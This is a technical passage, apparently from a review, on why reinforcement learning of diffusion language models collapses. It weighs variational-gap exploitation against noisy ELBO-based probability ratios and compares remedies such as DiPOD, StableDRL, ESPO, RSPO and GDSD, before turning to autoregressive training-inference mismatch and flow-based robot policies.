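On GSM8K at 256 tokens, the published scores are 86.1 percent for the mixture and 82.8 percent for the ELBO. Later papers list lower scores for the mixture: 83.9 from Raajesh and colleagues, 84.2 from Jiang and colleagues, and 84.9 from *Informed Masking* (2026), which proposes a different way to choose the masks.

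The gain on Sudoku is the largest, but it depends on tuning $\alpha$. The mixture scores 90.0 percent with $\alpha=1$, 84.6 with 1.5 and only 55.2 with 2, far below the ELBO's 82.4. Wang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by accuracy on the test problems, and the ELBO has no equivalent setting.

Using more masks per answer had a larger effect on Countdown than changing the surrogate. Going from two masks to four raised the mixture's score from 69.9 to 81.8 percent, although its MATH500 score fell from 38.4 to 37.6. More masks reduce estimation noise but also make the estimate of $U$ less biased, so this experiment doesn't separate the two effects. It does show that a new surrogate could easily gain a few points because it is easier to estimate from a few samples.

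Two other experiments fit the theory better. Using the upper bound on good answers as well as bad ones cut Countdown accuracy from 69.3 to 48.5 percent. A drop is expected because raising an upper bound doesn't force the likelihood up. However, MATH500 accuracy barely changed.

The other experiment avoided negative weights by adding a constant to the advantages, so that training only raised ELBOs. This closes the loophole for bad answers, but average Countdown accuracy reached only 25.4 percent with a plain policy gradient and 31.6 percent with GRPO. Such a constant would cancel out on average with exact likelihoods and enough samples, but with six answers per prompt, raising the ELBO of every answer, including the bad ones, evidently leaves too little signal to learn from.

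### Self-distillation

DiPOD aims to keep the ELBO close to the likelihood, so that it doesn't matter which of the two an update follows. In its idealized form, the algorithm alternates between two stages:

1. Freeze a copy of the current model, sample answers from it, and train the model to maximize the ELBO of those answers. This is self-distillation, because the model learns from its own output and not from rewards.
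2. Take several policy gradient steps with the ELBO or SPG's bounds, then make a new frozen copy and repeat.

The distillation stage works because the average ELBO on the frozen model's answers splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}[\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}[\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y)]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}[D_\theta(y)].$$

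The first part is constant, and the other two, the distance from the frozen model and the average gap, can't be negative. The best possible result is therefore a model that gives each answer the same probability as the frozen model does but has no gap. Its average reward is unchanged, and the next policy gradient step starts from a point where the ELBO's gradient is correct.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the next step then raises the true average reward. Let $\bar\theta$ be the parameters after distillation and $\bar D$ the average gap on that model's own answers. For a small enough step size $\eta$,

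$$J(\theta_{\text{new}})\;\ge\;J(\bar\theta)+\frac{\eta}{2}\Big(\lVert\nabla J(\bar\theta)\rVert^2-\kappa^2\bar D\Big),$$

where $\kappa\sqrt{\bar D}$ is the limit on the gradient's bias. The step must improve the reward if the true gradient is longer than that limit. If training eventually settles after a distillation stage that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best ELBO, the remaining gradient is at most $\kappa\sqrt\varepsilon$ and the average gap at most $\varepsilon$.

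The proof makes four assumptions:

- The average reward changes smoothly with the parameters.
- The gradient's bias is at most $\kappa\sqrt{\bar D}$, as Jiang and colleagues prove for the exact ELBO.
- Some setting of the parameters reproduces the current model's answers with no gap at all.
- Distillation comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable ELBO.

The last two are the hardest to accept for a large network. Pretraining also maximizes an ELBO, yet it left a sizable gap in the block model that Ivanov and colleagues measured. If distillation did no better, $\varepsilon$ would be about 37 nats for a 256-token answer, and the theorem would probably give no useful guarantee.

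The guarantee also compares the new model with the distilled one, so imperfect distillation could lower the reward before the policy gradient step raises it. For SPG, the assumption about bias holds only if the gradient of the upper bound becomes exact when the gap closes. The approximate bound $U$ lacks this property, as the copying model shows.

### The version used in practice

Running distillation to completion before every policy step would be expensive, so the practical version adds a small ELBO term to each ordinary update:

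$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big[G(y_j)+c\,\nabla_\theta\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(y_j)\Big].$$

Here $m$ is the number of sampled answers, $G$ is the gradient from the method that DiPOD modifies, and $c$ is 0.05 in the main language experiments. With the plain ELBO gradient, this is the same as adding 0.05 to every advantage. A bad answer with an advantage of −1 gets a weight of −0.95, so training still pushes it down almost as hard.

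If the answers come from the current model, the average gradient of their exact log-likelihood is zero, because probabilities always sum to one. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(y)\big]=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta D_\theta(y)\big].$$

On average, the added term's only effect is to reduce the gap. This is a strong argument for the remedy in principle, and it is consistent with the smaller gaps in the two-token model.

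Real training differs from this average in ways that could also make it more stable. SPG takes four updates on each batch, so after the first update the answers come from an older version of the model. The split into three parts shows that the added term then also penalizes distance from that older version. SPG has no clipping and no other penalty of this kind. Any such penalty might prevent a collapse, but Jiang and colleagues did not test an ordinary distance penalty for comparison.

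Raising the ELBO of answers from a confidence-based decoder also moves the random-order distribution toward what that decoder writes, which may reduce decoder mismatch.

### Results with DiPOD

Jiang and colleagues added the term to two methods on LLaDA-8B. One is the plain ELBO gradient, which they built by substituting ELBOs for the likelihoods in d1's version of GRPO. The other is SPG with the mixture. The table shows percent accuracy for 256-token answers. The Sudoku prompts include no solved examples.

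| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ELBO | 81.5 | 36.6 | 12.5 | 6.9 |
| Plain ELBO with DiPOD | 83.2 | 37.0 | 75.4 | 25.8 |
| SPG | 84.2 | 37.8 | 52.0 | 25.1 |
| SPG with DiPOD | 84.9 | 40.0 | 80.1 | 97.6 |

The gains are very large on the two puzzles but small on the two math tests, where Jiang and colleagues suspect that the model's fixed answer length limits its reasoning. On Countdown, training with the plain ELBO left the model below the 16.8 percent that LLaDA-8B scores without any reinforcement learning. The reward curves also show steadier training with DiPOD. Exploitation would produce this pattern, but the baselines give reasons for doubt.

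Wang and colleagues also trained with the ELBO on both good and bad answers, and their model scored 66.0 percent on Countdown at the same length. Using the ELBO therefore does not necessarily lead to the failure seen in the other program, where the model scored 12.5 percent. The two programs differ in several ways, including the masks and the use of probability ratios, and noise in those ratios can also make training collapse.

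The SPG baseline on Countdown is also low. Jiang and colleagues report 52.0 percent at 256 tokens, whereas Wang and colleagues published 70.7 percent. DiPOD's lead is 28 points over the first figure but 9 over the second.

At other lengths DiPOD does worse than SPG. On Countdown it scores 44.5 percent at 128 tokens and 55.5 percent at 512, compared with 68.8 and 70.3 percent for SPG. DiPOD's average over the three lengths is about 60 percent, compared with about 70 percent for SPG's published results. DiPOD's drop is odd, because SPG's Countdown answers average only 75 to 79 tokens whatever the limit.

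Results on Sudoku are even less consistent. DiPOD scores 97.6 percent at 256 tokens, but only 25.0 at 128 and 36.4 at 512. SPG scores 44.4 and 40.6 at those two lengths. Jiang and colleagues observe that Sudoku runs tend to settle near 25, 40 or 100 percent, so a single run that reaches the top level may be due to the remedy or to luck.

A shortage of correct answers could also explain SPG's low Sudoku score. Wang and colleagues added three solved examples to the prompt because the model otherwise produced very few answers it could learn from. With those examples, SPG reaches 94.0 percent at 256 tokens, and DiPOD's remaining advantage is reaching that score sooner.

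Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation more directly in *Beyond On-Policy Exploration*. Without solved examples, SPG and other methods that learn only from the model's own answers stayed below 30 percent on Sudoku. When they mixed in answers of suitable length from a stronger autoregressive model, accuracy exceeded 89 percent at all three lengths. Their method has no term to control the gap, so a loose bound cannot be the only obstacle on this task.

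Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that results can differ substantially between random seeds, and they use the same seeds as SPG's public code to keep the comparison fair. Sharing seeds doesn't remove the effect of chance, because the runs diverge once the methods make different updates and the models generate different answers. Only repeated runs with many seeds could show how much of the difference in results comes from the method.

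The choice of coefficient raises a similar concern. Jiang and colleagues tried eight values on Countdown, using SPG as the base method and the same seed throughout.

| Coefficient $c$ | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52.0 |
| 0.01 | 53.9 |
| 0.03 | 55.5 |
| 0.05 | 80.1 |
| 0.055 | 76.6 |
| 0.06 | 71.1 |
| 0.07 | 52.7 |
| 0.10 | 55.9 |

Their explanation is that a small coefficient controls the gap too weakly and a large one interferes with learning from rewards. That would produce a peak, but not necessarily such a narrow one. Accuracy rises by 25 points between coefficients of 0.03 and 0.05, then falls by 27 between 0.05 and 0.07. Even at 0.07, the added term changes each advantage by less than a tenth. There could be a sharp threshold, or runs could end at either a high or a low level partly by chance, as on Sudoku.

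### The gap on a full-size model

Measuring the gap during training would settle much of this. Jiang and colleagues plot it only for the two-token model. On LLaDA-8B they infer it from rewards and accuracy. Wang and colleagues also compare accuracies and reward curves without reporting the gap. *Generative Frontiers* (2026), a paper on evaluating diffusion language models, calls the gap "generally intractable to compute".

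Other researchers explain the same instability differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) attributes unreliable policy gradients to training on contexts that differ from those in decoding. Tang and colleagues, who developed GDSD, blame both this mismatch and the gap, which they call non-negligible based on earlier work.

GDSD does not use the ELBO. For each partly masked answer, it shifts the older model's log-probability for the hidden tokens in proportion to the advantage, then uses a squared loss to train the new model to match the result. A bad answer therefore has a finite target in every context, whereas an ELBO can keep falling because of a few contexts alone.

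Tang and colleagues report that GDSD improves accuracy over earlier ELBO-based methods by up to 19.6 percent on planning tasks with Dream-7B, and by 0.6 to 5 percent with LLaDA-8B. GDSD removes both the ELBO and the probability ratio, so these gains don't show which one's error made the earlier methods less accurate.

A rough measurement of the gap on LLaDA-8B looks feasible. When the orders don't disagree too strongly, the gap is about half the variance of the answer's log-probability across random orders:

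$$D_\theta(y)\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_\sigma\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid\sigma)\big].$$

In the two-token model this gives the familiar $\delta^2/8$. Scoring a 256-token answer along one order takes 256 passes of the network, so scoring 100 answers along 20 orders each would take 512,000 passes, as many as SPG's decoder needs to write 4,000 answers. The approximation is poor when a few orders dominate, but it could still reveal a trend. If, during training, the variance grew for bad answers but not for good ones, and grew less with SPG or DiPOD, that would be much more direct evidence of exploitation than any of the accuracy figures.

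## Reward collapse from noisy probability ratios

Random estimation error can also make reward climb and then collapse, even when the variational gap doesn't widen. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of LLaDA-8B with an ELBO-based version of GRPO, and the reward collapsed after about 300 steps. Jiang and colleagues attribute this kind of instability to the gap, but Zhong and colleagues attribute it to noise in the probability ratios. Their remedy, StableDRL, appeared in March 2026. It changes how much each answer counts in an update but doesn't tighten the bound.

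### How a symmetric error becomes a lopsided update

Training programs usually estimate each ELBO from five random masks or fewer. If $\eta$ is the error of an estimate, the estimated ratio is

$$\hat\rho=\exp\big(\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta-\mathrm{ELBO}_{\text{old}}\big)\cdot\exp\big(\eta_\theta-\eta_{\text{old}}\big).$$

Suppose the model has not changed, so the ratio should be 1. If the error in the exponent is 5 or −5 nats with equal probability, the error averages zero, but the estimated ratio is either 148 or 0.007, so it averages 74 instead of 1. More realistic errors have the same effect. If they were normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 nats, half the estimated ratios would be below 1, but the average would be 90.

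Clipping limits such errors in only one direction for each kind of answer. GRPO uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms. For a bad answer with a high ratio, that is the unclipped term, because it is more negative. If the probabilities are exact, a ratio of 148 means that the model has become far more likely to write the bad answer, so a large correction is appropriate. A high ratio caused by noise doesn't reflect such a change, so the correction is unwarranted.

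The table shows the weight GRPO puts on an answer's gradient in the example, with clipping at 0.8 and 1.2. The correct weights are 1 for the good answer and −1 for the bad one.

| Advantage | Error in the exponent | Estimated ratio | Weight on the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +5 | 148 | 0 |
| +1 | −5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| −1 | +5 | 148 | −148 |
| −1 | −5 | 0.007 | 0 |

With symmetric noise, the good answer gets an average weight of 0.003 and the bad answer gets −74. This almost eliminates learning from good answers and makes the penalty on bad ones 74 times too strong.

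Zhong and colleagues observed individual probability ratios of around 100,000. If the model has barely changed, a ratio that large means the log ratio is off by about 11.5 nats. One answer with such a ratio and a negative advantage can outweigh all the others in its group. In their plots, a few of these outliers coincide with gradients thousands of times larger than usual.

A noise spike needs a ratio well above 1 on a bad answer. Exploitation pushes the ratio below 1, because a wider gap on a bad answer lowers its ELBO. Both failures involve answers with negative advantages, so the direction of the ratio is more informative than showing that the trouble starts with those answers.

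### Whether the noise feeds itself

The explanation also includes a feedback loop. An oversized update changes the model abruptly, which moves the ELBOs of the remaining answers away from their old values. In the formula for $\hat\rho$, this drift multiplies the noise, making another oversized update more likely. For example, if an answer's exact ratio has risen from 1 to 3, an error of 5 nats produces an estimated ratio of 445 instead of 148.

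Zhong and colleagues prove a version of this under several conditions. One is that lowering the ELBO of one bad answer raises that of another, which requires their gradients to oppose each other. This won't always hold, since bad answers to the same prompt often share mistakes. The proof also covers only repeated updates on a single batch. At the next batch, the current model becomes the old model and the measured drift returns to zero. The theorem therefore explains how a few updates can go badly wrong, but a decline over hundreds of steps also requires lasting damage to the model.

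Measurements of gradient spikes support the loop more directly. Zhong and colleagues counted a spike whenever the gradient was more than 30 percent larger than its average over the previous 50 steps. Spikes became more frequent under GRPO before the reward collapsed, but stayed rare under StableDRL. However, they ran GRPO on GSM8K and StableDRL on Countdown, so part of the difference may come from the task.

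A stress test on GSM8K avoids that problem. For 70 percent of the answers, the program scored the current model on easy masks, which hide few tokens near the end of the answer, and the old model on hard masks, which hide many tokens near the beginning. This inflates the ratios without changing the answers or their rewards. The GRPO baseline collapsed late in ordinary training but immediately under the stress test, whereas StableDRL lost only a little reward. This is good evidence that inflated ratios can cause a collapse, but weaker evidence that ordinary noise inflates them enough to do so, because the test deliberately inflates the ratios and gives the two models different masks. Programs normally use the same masks for both models so that much of the noise cancels, as in LLaDA 1.5.

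### Clipping every ratio and dividing by the sum

StableDRL makes two changes to the update. It clips every ratio, whatever the sign of the advantage, and it divides by the sum of the clipped ratios instead of the number of answers:

$$\frac{\sum_j w_j A_j g_j}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad w_j=\mathrm{clip}(\hat\rho_j,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon).$$

Here $g_j$ is the gradient of the surrogate for answer $j$. An answer outside the limits keeps a capped weight, whereas ordinary clipping can remove its gradient. Zhong and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 5, which caps each weight at 6. The lower limit is negative and has no effect, because ratios are always positive.

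Dividing by the sum makes the update a weighted average of the answers' contributions, so it can't be larger than the largest contribution. If noise pushed every ratio in a group to 6, the update with clipping alone would be six times as large as with ratios of 1, but the division removes this common factor.

Suppose a group has eight answers whose ratios should all be 1, but noise raises the ratio of one bad answer to 148. The next table shows each answer's weight before it is multiplied by the answer's advantage.

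| Method | Weight of the noisy answer | Weight of each other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unclipped ratios, divided by 8 | 18.5 | 0.125 |
| Clipping only | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Division by the sum only | 0.95 | 0.006 |
| Both | 0.46 | 0.08 |

Dividing by the sum keeps the total weight at 1, but without clipping, the noisy answer gets nearly all of that weight. Even with both clipping and division, that answer counts six times as much as any other, so StableDRL limits the noisy ratio's effect without correcting the ratio.

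The ablations fit this arithmetic. Without clipping, the reward collapsed quickly. Without the division, training lasted longer, but the size of the updates fluctuated and the reward eventually fell. Training was stable with the clipping threshold $\varepsilon$ at 1 or 5 and collapsed suddenly at 100 or 1,000.

With both changes, Zhong and colleagues trained all the model's weights for more than 1,000 steps without a collapse. The table compares accuracy in percent, averaged over answer lengths of 128, 256 and 512 tokens. ESPO, the GRPO baseline in their stability experiments, is an ELBO-based method from *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*.

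| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPO | 82.0 | 39.5 | 81.0 | 86.0 |
| SPG with the mixture | 83.0 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |
| StableDRL | 84.2 | 41.8 | 83.5 | 91.5 |

StableDRL has the best average on every test, but it leads the better of ESPO and SPG by only 1.2 to 2.5 points. Zhong and colleagues note that ESPO and SPG limit instability by stopping training early or by training only a small set of added weights. Part of StableDRL's lead could therefore come from training the whole model for longer.

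### Collapse with the ratio fixed at 1

In the same series of experiments, Zhong and colleagues ran a plain policy gradient with every ratio fixed at 1, which removes the exponentiated noise. The reward still collapsed, so noisy ratios cannot be the only cause.

One possible cause is outdated answers. If a program makes several updates on one batch, the later updates use answers from an earlier version of the model, and a fixed ratio doesn't correct for that. Zhong and colleagues blame this for the collapse of SPG, which also uses no ratio and failed in both the ordinary run and the stress test.

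ESPO gives some reason to doubt that outdated answers are enough to cause the collapse. It divides the log of the ratio by the answer's length, so for a 256-token answer a true ratio of 100 becomes 1.02, which makes its correction for outdated answers very weak. In its developers' experiments, it still reached similarly high rewards on Countdown and Sudoku with different numbers of updates per batch, from eight upward. The setups differ in other ways, so this doesn't rule out outdated answers as the explanation.

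A widening gap would also cause a collapse with the ratio fixed at 1, because the plain policy gradient pushes down the ELBO of every bad answer without clipping to limit the fall within a batch. Random error in the gradient itself is another possible cause, since the program still estimates each ELBO from a few masks. This error averages out over many updates, but a single update can be far too large.

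Two further runs would narrow down the cause of the collapse. The first would make only one update per batch. The correct ratio would then be exactly 1 and no answer would be outdated, so a collapse would have to come from something else. The second would repeat the first with many more masks per answer, which would reduce the gradient noise but leave the incentive to widen the gap.

The existing runs are evidence against the gap being the sole cause of collapse. StableDRL takes its gradients from SPG's mixture of bounds, which leaves part of the loophole open, yet SPG collapsed and StableDRL did not. StableDRL's weights may limit the gap slightly, because an answer whose ELBO has fallen gets less weight in the next update on the same batch, but this effect is probably small with only two updates per batch. Zhong and colleagues did not measure the gap, so it may still have grown without causing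 a collapse.

Noise and exploitation can also make each other worse. In the two-token model, the update that moves the probabilities of AA under the two orders from 0.25 each to 0.49 and 0.01 widens the gap and adds noise. Before the update, the log-probability of AA is −1.39 under either order. Afterward, it is −0.71 under one order and −4.61 under the other, so an estimate from a random order becomes very noisy. A rise in noise during training therefore doesn't prove that the noise came before the exploitation.

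### Reducing the noise without changing the gap

If noise is the main problem, a more precise estimate of the same ELBO should improve training. *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* provides a fairly clean test of this with its method, GDPO. The paper separates the noise caused by the random masking rate from the noise caused by the choice of which tokens to mask at that rate. Across 1,000 text samples, most of the variance came from the masking rate.

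They therefore stopped drawing the rate at random. The ELBO is the area under a curve that shows the expected score at each masking rate, and this curve turned out to be smooth and simple. A standard numerical method, Gaussian quadrature, can estimate such an area from a few fixed rates $t_1,\dots,t_N$ with suitable weights $a_1,\dots,a_N$:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(y)\approx\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{a_n}{t_n}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid y_{t_n}).$$

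Each rate needs one random mask and one pass of the network. The fixed rates introduce a small systematic error but remove most of the variance. Measured against a reference value from 1,024 random masks, the estimate had lower error and variance than ordinary random sampling. Two or three rates gave most of the benefit.

The developers then trained four models on Countdown, changing only the estimator. More precise estimators led to higher accuracy, and three fixed rates outperformed random sampling even when random sampling used more passes. All four models trained on an estimate of the same ELBO and had the same incentive to widen the gap, so the differences show that estimation noise slows or limits learning, but not how much of a problem the gap was.

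In the full experiments, GDPO was applied after supervised training and reached 74.2 percent on Countdown with 256-token answers. The single-pass method d1, applied after its own supervised training, reached 32.0 percent. In the same comparison on Sudoku, GDPO reached 26.4 percent and d1 reached 16.7 percent, so lower noise was not enough to solve that task.

ESPO reduces the effect of noise on the ratio instead of the noise itself:

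$$\hat\rho=\exp\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(y)-\mathrm{ELBO}_{\text{old}}(y)}{L}\right).$$

When the log ratio is divided by the number of tokens, an error of 5 nats in a 256-token answer changes the ratio from 1 to 1.02 instead of 148. ESPO's developers found the version without this division unusable in practice. Zhong and colleagues use ESPO as their baseline, but the formula they analyze omits the division. With the division, a ratio of 100,000 for a 256-token answer would require a difference of about 2,900 nats, so their largest ratios may refer to the undivided form.

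ESPO also uses one ratio for the whole answer, whereas some earlier methods calculated a ratio for each token from its contribution to the ELBO. A token's contribution is its log-probability divided by the masking rate, so at a rate of 0.05, a real change of 0.1 nats becomes 2 nats, which gives a ratio of 7.4. Using the same masks for both models doesn't prevent this. On Sudoku, training with one ratio per token improved at first and then collapsed, while training with one ratio per answer was stable. With single-pass estimates in place of ELBOs, neither version learned much.

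Another experiment in the ESPO paper changed only the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. With $d=\mathrm{ELBO}_{\text{ref}}-\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta$, the usual penalty is $e^{d}-1-d$, which again exponentiates a noisy difference. The Sudoku reward stayed low with this penalty but rose steadily with $d^2/2$. The result fits the noise explanation, but the squared penalty also discourages any large fall in an answer's ELBO, including one caused by a widening gap.

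Drawing two or four masks instead of one made ESPO learn much faster on Sudoku but helped little on Countdown. In a coding experiment, using four masks instead of one increased training time by only 61 percent, because generating the answers takes most of the time.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, reduce the variance by changing how the model generates answers. In their main setting, they copy 5 percent of the tokens from an earlier answer and fill in the last few tokens in one step. They prove that the variance of the ELBO difference limits the bias and variance of the GRPO loss. As in the corresponding theorem for LLaDA 1.5, the bias is relative to a loss with exact ELBOs, so the result doesn't account for the gap.

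ELBO-based ratios do not always lead to collapse. *LLaDA2.1* (2026) describes a block-level version that adds up the contributions of all blocks in a single pass per masking step. It reports that this method was stable for longer texts and larger training runs than earlier work had managed.

### Training without a ratio

Some methods avoid the exponentiated error by leaving the ratio out of the objective. In wd1, Tang and colleagues weight the log-probability of each answer in a group by

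$$\frac{e^{\psi A_j}}{\sum_k e^{\psi A_k}}-\frac{e^{-\psi A_j}}{\sum_k e^{-\psi A_k}},$$

where $\psi$ is a constant. The weight is positive for answers with high rewards, negative for those with low rewards, and zero if all rewards are equal. It depends only on the rewards, so noise in the likelihood estimate cannot inflate it. However, the method still lowers a surrogate for bad answers and never checks how far the surrogate has already fallen. With an ELBO, this would leave the loophole open.

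Its results vary widely between experiments. On Sudoku with 256-token answers, its developers report 76.4 percent, but Zhong and colleagues list 32.1 percent and the ESPO paper 22.0 percent.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models*, try to give each answer a stopping point. Their method, RSPO, measures how much the answer's ELBO per token has changed since the start of training and subtracts the average change in the batch. If the result is $\delta_j$, the answer's weight is

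$$A_j-\lambda\delta_j.$$

The weight reaches zero when $\delta_j=A_j/\lambda$ and changes sign beyond it. A bad answer's ELBO therefore has a finite target, whether it falls because of noise, a wider gap or a real drop in likelihood. The comparison is always with the original model, so the target doesn't move with each batch as GRPO's limit does.

Yu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01, so the target for an answer with an advantage of −1 is very distant, at 100 nats per token below the average. If the answer's ELBO fell by 1 nat per token relative to the average, or 256 nats in total for a full answer, its weight would change only from −1 to −0.99. The feedback can therefore matter only for scores that have moved extremely far. Without the feedback, the reward on Sudoku rose early but leveled off lower, and the scores spread out much more within each batch. The reward was also worse with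 $\lambda=1$, which they attribute to noisy ELBOs having too much influence on the updates.

RSPO reached 92.1 percent on Sudoku and 78.8 percent on Countdown with 256-token answers. Yu and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best test accuracy, which favors their method somewhat. They also split the Sudoku puzzles their own way, with no solutions shared between training and testing, so the Sudoku score is not directly comparable with most others.

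GDSD drops the ELBO as well as the ratio and trains each prediction toward a finite target. Tang and colleagues compared it with ESPO on Dream-7B. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the three answer lengths.

| Method | Sudoku | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| ESPO | 71.8 | 66.8 |
| GDSD without centering | 81.3 | 67.5 |
| GDSD with centering | 91.4 | 83.5 |

The full GDSD method leads by 19.6 points on Sudoku, but about half of that comes from centering. This step subtracts the average log-probability over the whole vocabulary at each position, which removes an unknown constant from the target and keeps the network's outputs from drifting. On Countdown, GDSD without centering is less than a point ahead of ESPO, so nearly all the gain there comes from centering. Dropping the ELBO and the ratio therefore did not produce most of the improvement by itself. On LLaDA-8B, centering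 raised the Sudoku average from 89.4 to 91.0 percent but lowered the Countdown average from 83.1 to 80.4 percent.

### Autoregressive models, where the probability is known

Autoregressive models can suffer a similar collapse even though their likelihoods are exact. Developers usually generate answers with one program, built for speed, and train the model with another. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights, because they use different numerical precision and add numbers in different orders.

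Let $p$ be the training program's probability for a token and $q$ the generating program's. The correct ratio then has two factors:

$$\frac{p_\theta}{q_{\text{old}}}=\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{old}}}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q_{\text{old}}}.$$

The first factor measures how far training has changed the model, and the second should be 1. If the program leaves out the second factor, it treats the answers as samples from a slightly different model than the one that generated them.

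*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the probabilities from the generating and training programs differed little on average in each batch, but that those for a few tokens differed by as much as 1.0, the largest difference possible. *LongCat-Next* (2026), which describes a model that handles other media as well as text, traced many collapses to one or a few tokens with large differences in an answer. The generating program might give such a token a probability above 0.4 while the training program gave it 0.01. For the remaining tokens in the same answer, the difference was about 0.001.

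This error is not exploitation, because the gradient passes only through the training program's probabilities and treats the other program's recorded probabilities as constants. An update therefore cannot improve the objective by making the two programs disagree. These models also have no variational gap. Reward can thus rise and then collapse without any loophole in the likelihood, and a few extreme errors may be enough to cause this.

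Studies differ on whether the error grows during training. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the numerical part stays roughly constant while the difference due to model updates grows. In the LongCat-Next runs, answers with at least one severe mismatch became more common as the gradients grew and the model's predictions became more random. Both findings can hold if the typical error stays the same but large errors become more frequent. The LongCat-Next result is only a correlation, so the mismatches may partly result from the collapse.

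Several remedies act on the numerical error directly. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* lists two from 2025. Qi and colleagues trained in FP16, a 16-bit number format, and He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, wrote arithmetic routines whose results do not depend on how many requests the computer processes together. Truncated importance sampling, also from 2025, keeps the second factor of the ratio but caps it. LongCat-Next's developers prevented the collapse by filtering out data with severe mismatches, while other approaches delayed it by only a few steps.

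Developers can check any of these remedies by computing the same token's probability in both programs. This check doesn't work for the likelihood of a masked diffusion model, because even with perfect arithmetic, developers would still have to sum over all the orders in which the tokens can be unmasked.

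## Robot controllers and image generators trained with bound-based ratios

Diffusion models for robot control and image generation produce continuous numbers, such as joint positions or pixel values, instead of tokens. Their likelihoods also take a lot of computation, so developers often use a bound as a surrogate in reinforcement learning. For a small robot controller, however, the exact probability ratio is practical to compute, so researchers can compare training with and without the surrogate.

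### Denoising loss in place of a likelihood

A flow model turns random noise into an action or a picture by moving it along a velocity that a network predicts. For training, a program mixes an action $a$ with noise $\epsilon$ and asks the network for the direction from one to the other:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,a+t\,\epsilon,\qquad \mathcal L_\theta(a)=\mathbb E_{t,\epsilon}\Big[w(t)\,\big\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t)-(\epsilon-a)\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

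Here $v_\theta$ is the predicted velocity and $w(t)$ is the weight on each noise level. To generate an action, the model starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and follows the velocity to $t=0$ in a few steps. Computing the exact likelihood of an action requires running these steps backward to find the noise it came from, then calculating how much the steps stretch or squeeze the surrounding space.

The denoising loss $\mathcal L_\theta(a)$ takes a single network pass per noise sample. With weights proportional to $(1-t)/t$, it equals the negative ELBO up to a constant. Implementations often set $w(t)=1$ instead, as Diffusion-DPO does, which makes the loss only loosely a bound.

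McAllister and colleagues introduced FPO (flow policy optimization) for robot control in July 2025. It keeps the clipped objective of PPO but replaces the probability ratio with

$$\hat\rho=\exp\big(\mathcal L_{\text{old}}(a)-\mathcal L_\theta(a)\big).$$

If the loss on an action falls, FPO treats the action as having become more probable.

### A ratio that moves while the likelihood stays put

Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *GenPO++*, show that this ratio has the same error as in masked diffusion models when the loss is an exact negative ELBO:

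$$\hat\rho=\rho\,\exp\big(D_{\text{old}}-D_\theta\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the true ratio and $D$ the variational gap. The gradient of the unclipped objective is

$$\nabla_\theta(A\hat\rho)=A\,\hat\rho\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)-\nabla_\theta D_\theta(a)\big].$$

If the first term in the brackets is zero, the update still changes the gap but leaves the action's likelihood unchanged to first order.

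A one-dimensional policy shows how this can happen. Suppose a perfectly trained flow model generates a single number with a standard normal distribution. Now change its velocities so that every value is displaced by $t(1-t)$ on its way from noise to action. The displacement is zero at both ends, so each noise value still leads to the same action and no likelihood changes. But the predicted velocities are now wrong at almost every noise level. For the action 0, the loss with $w(t)=1$ rises by 0.44 and the ratio falls from 1 to 0.64, which FPO would treat as a large drop in probability.

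Some of the error in this example is decoder mismatch. The ELBO describes a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, but the one used here adds none.

### Exact ratios on simulated robots

GenPO++, which appeared in June 2026, avoids the surrogate by changing how the model takes its steps. An ordinary step is hard to undo because the velocity depends on the starting point, which is the unknown. Hu and colleagues therefore compute each new value from the two before it:

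$$x_{\text{next}}=x+h\,v+\sigma\,\big(x_{\text{prev}}-x+h\,v\big).$$

Here $v$ is the velocity at the current value $x$, and $h$ is the step length. The program keeps $x_{\text{next}}$ and $x$, so it can evaluate $v$ and solve for $x_{\text{prev}}$. Each step changes volume by a factor that depends only on the constant $\sigma$ and the number of action dimensions, so this factor cancels in the ratio. The ratio is then the probability of the starting noise recovered by the new model, divided by that of the noise recovered by the old model.

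The resulting ratio is exact for the pair made up of the final action and the value one step before it, but not for the action alone. Hu and colleagues prove that averaging this ratio over the earlier value gives the action's true ratio, so the unclipped objective is correct. Clipping still acts on the pair's ratio, much as it does on path ratios in masked diffusion models.

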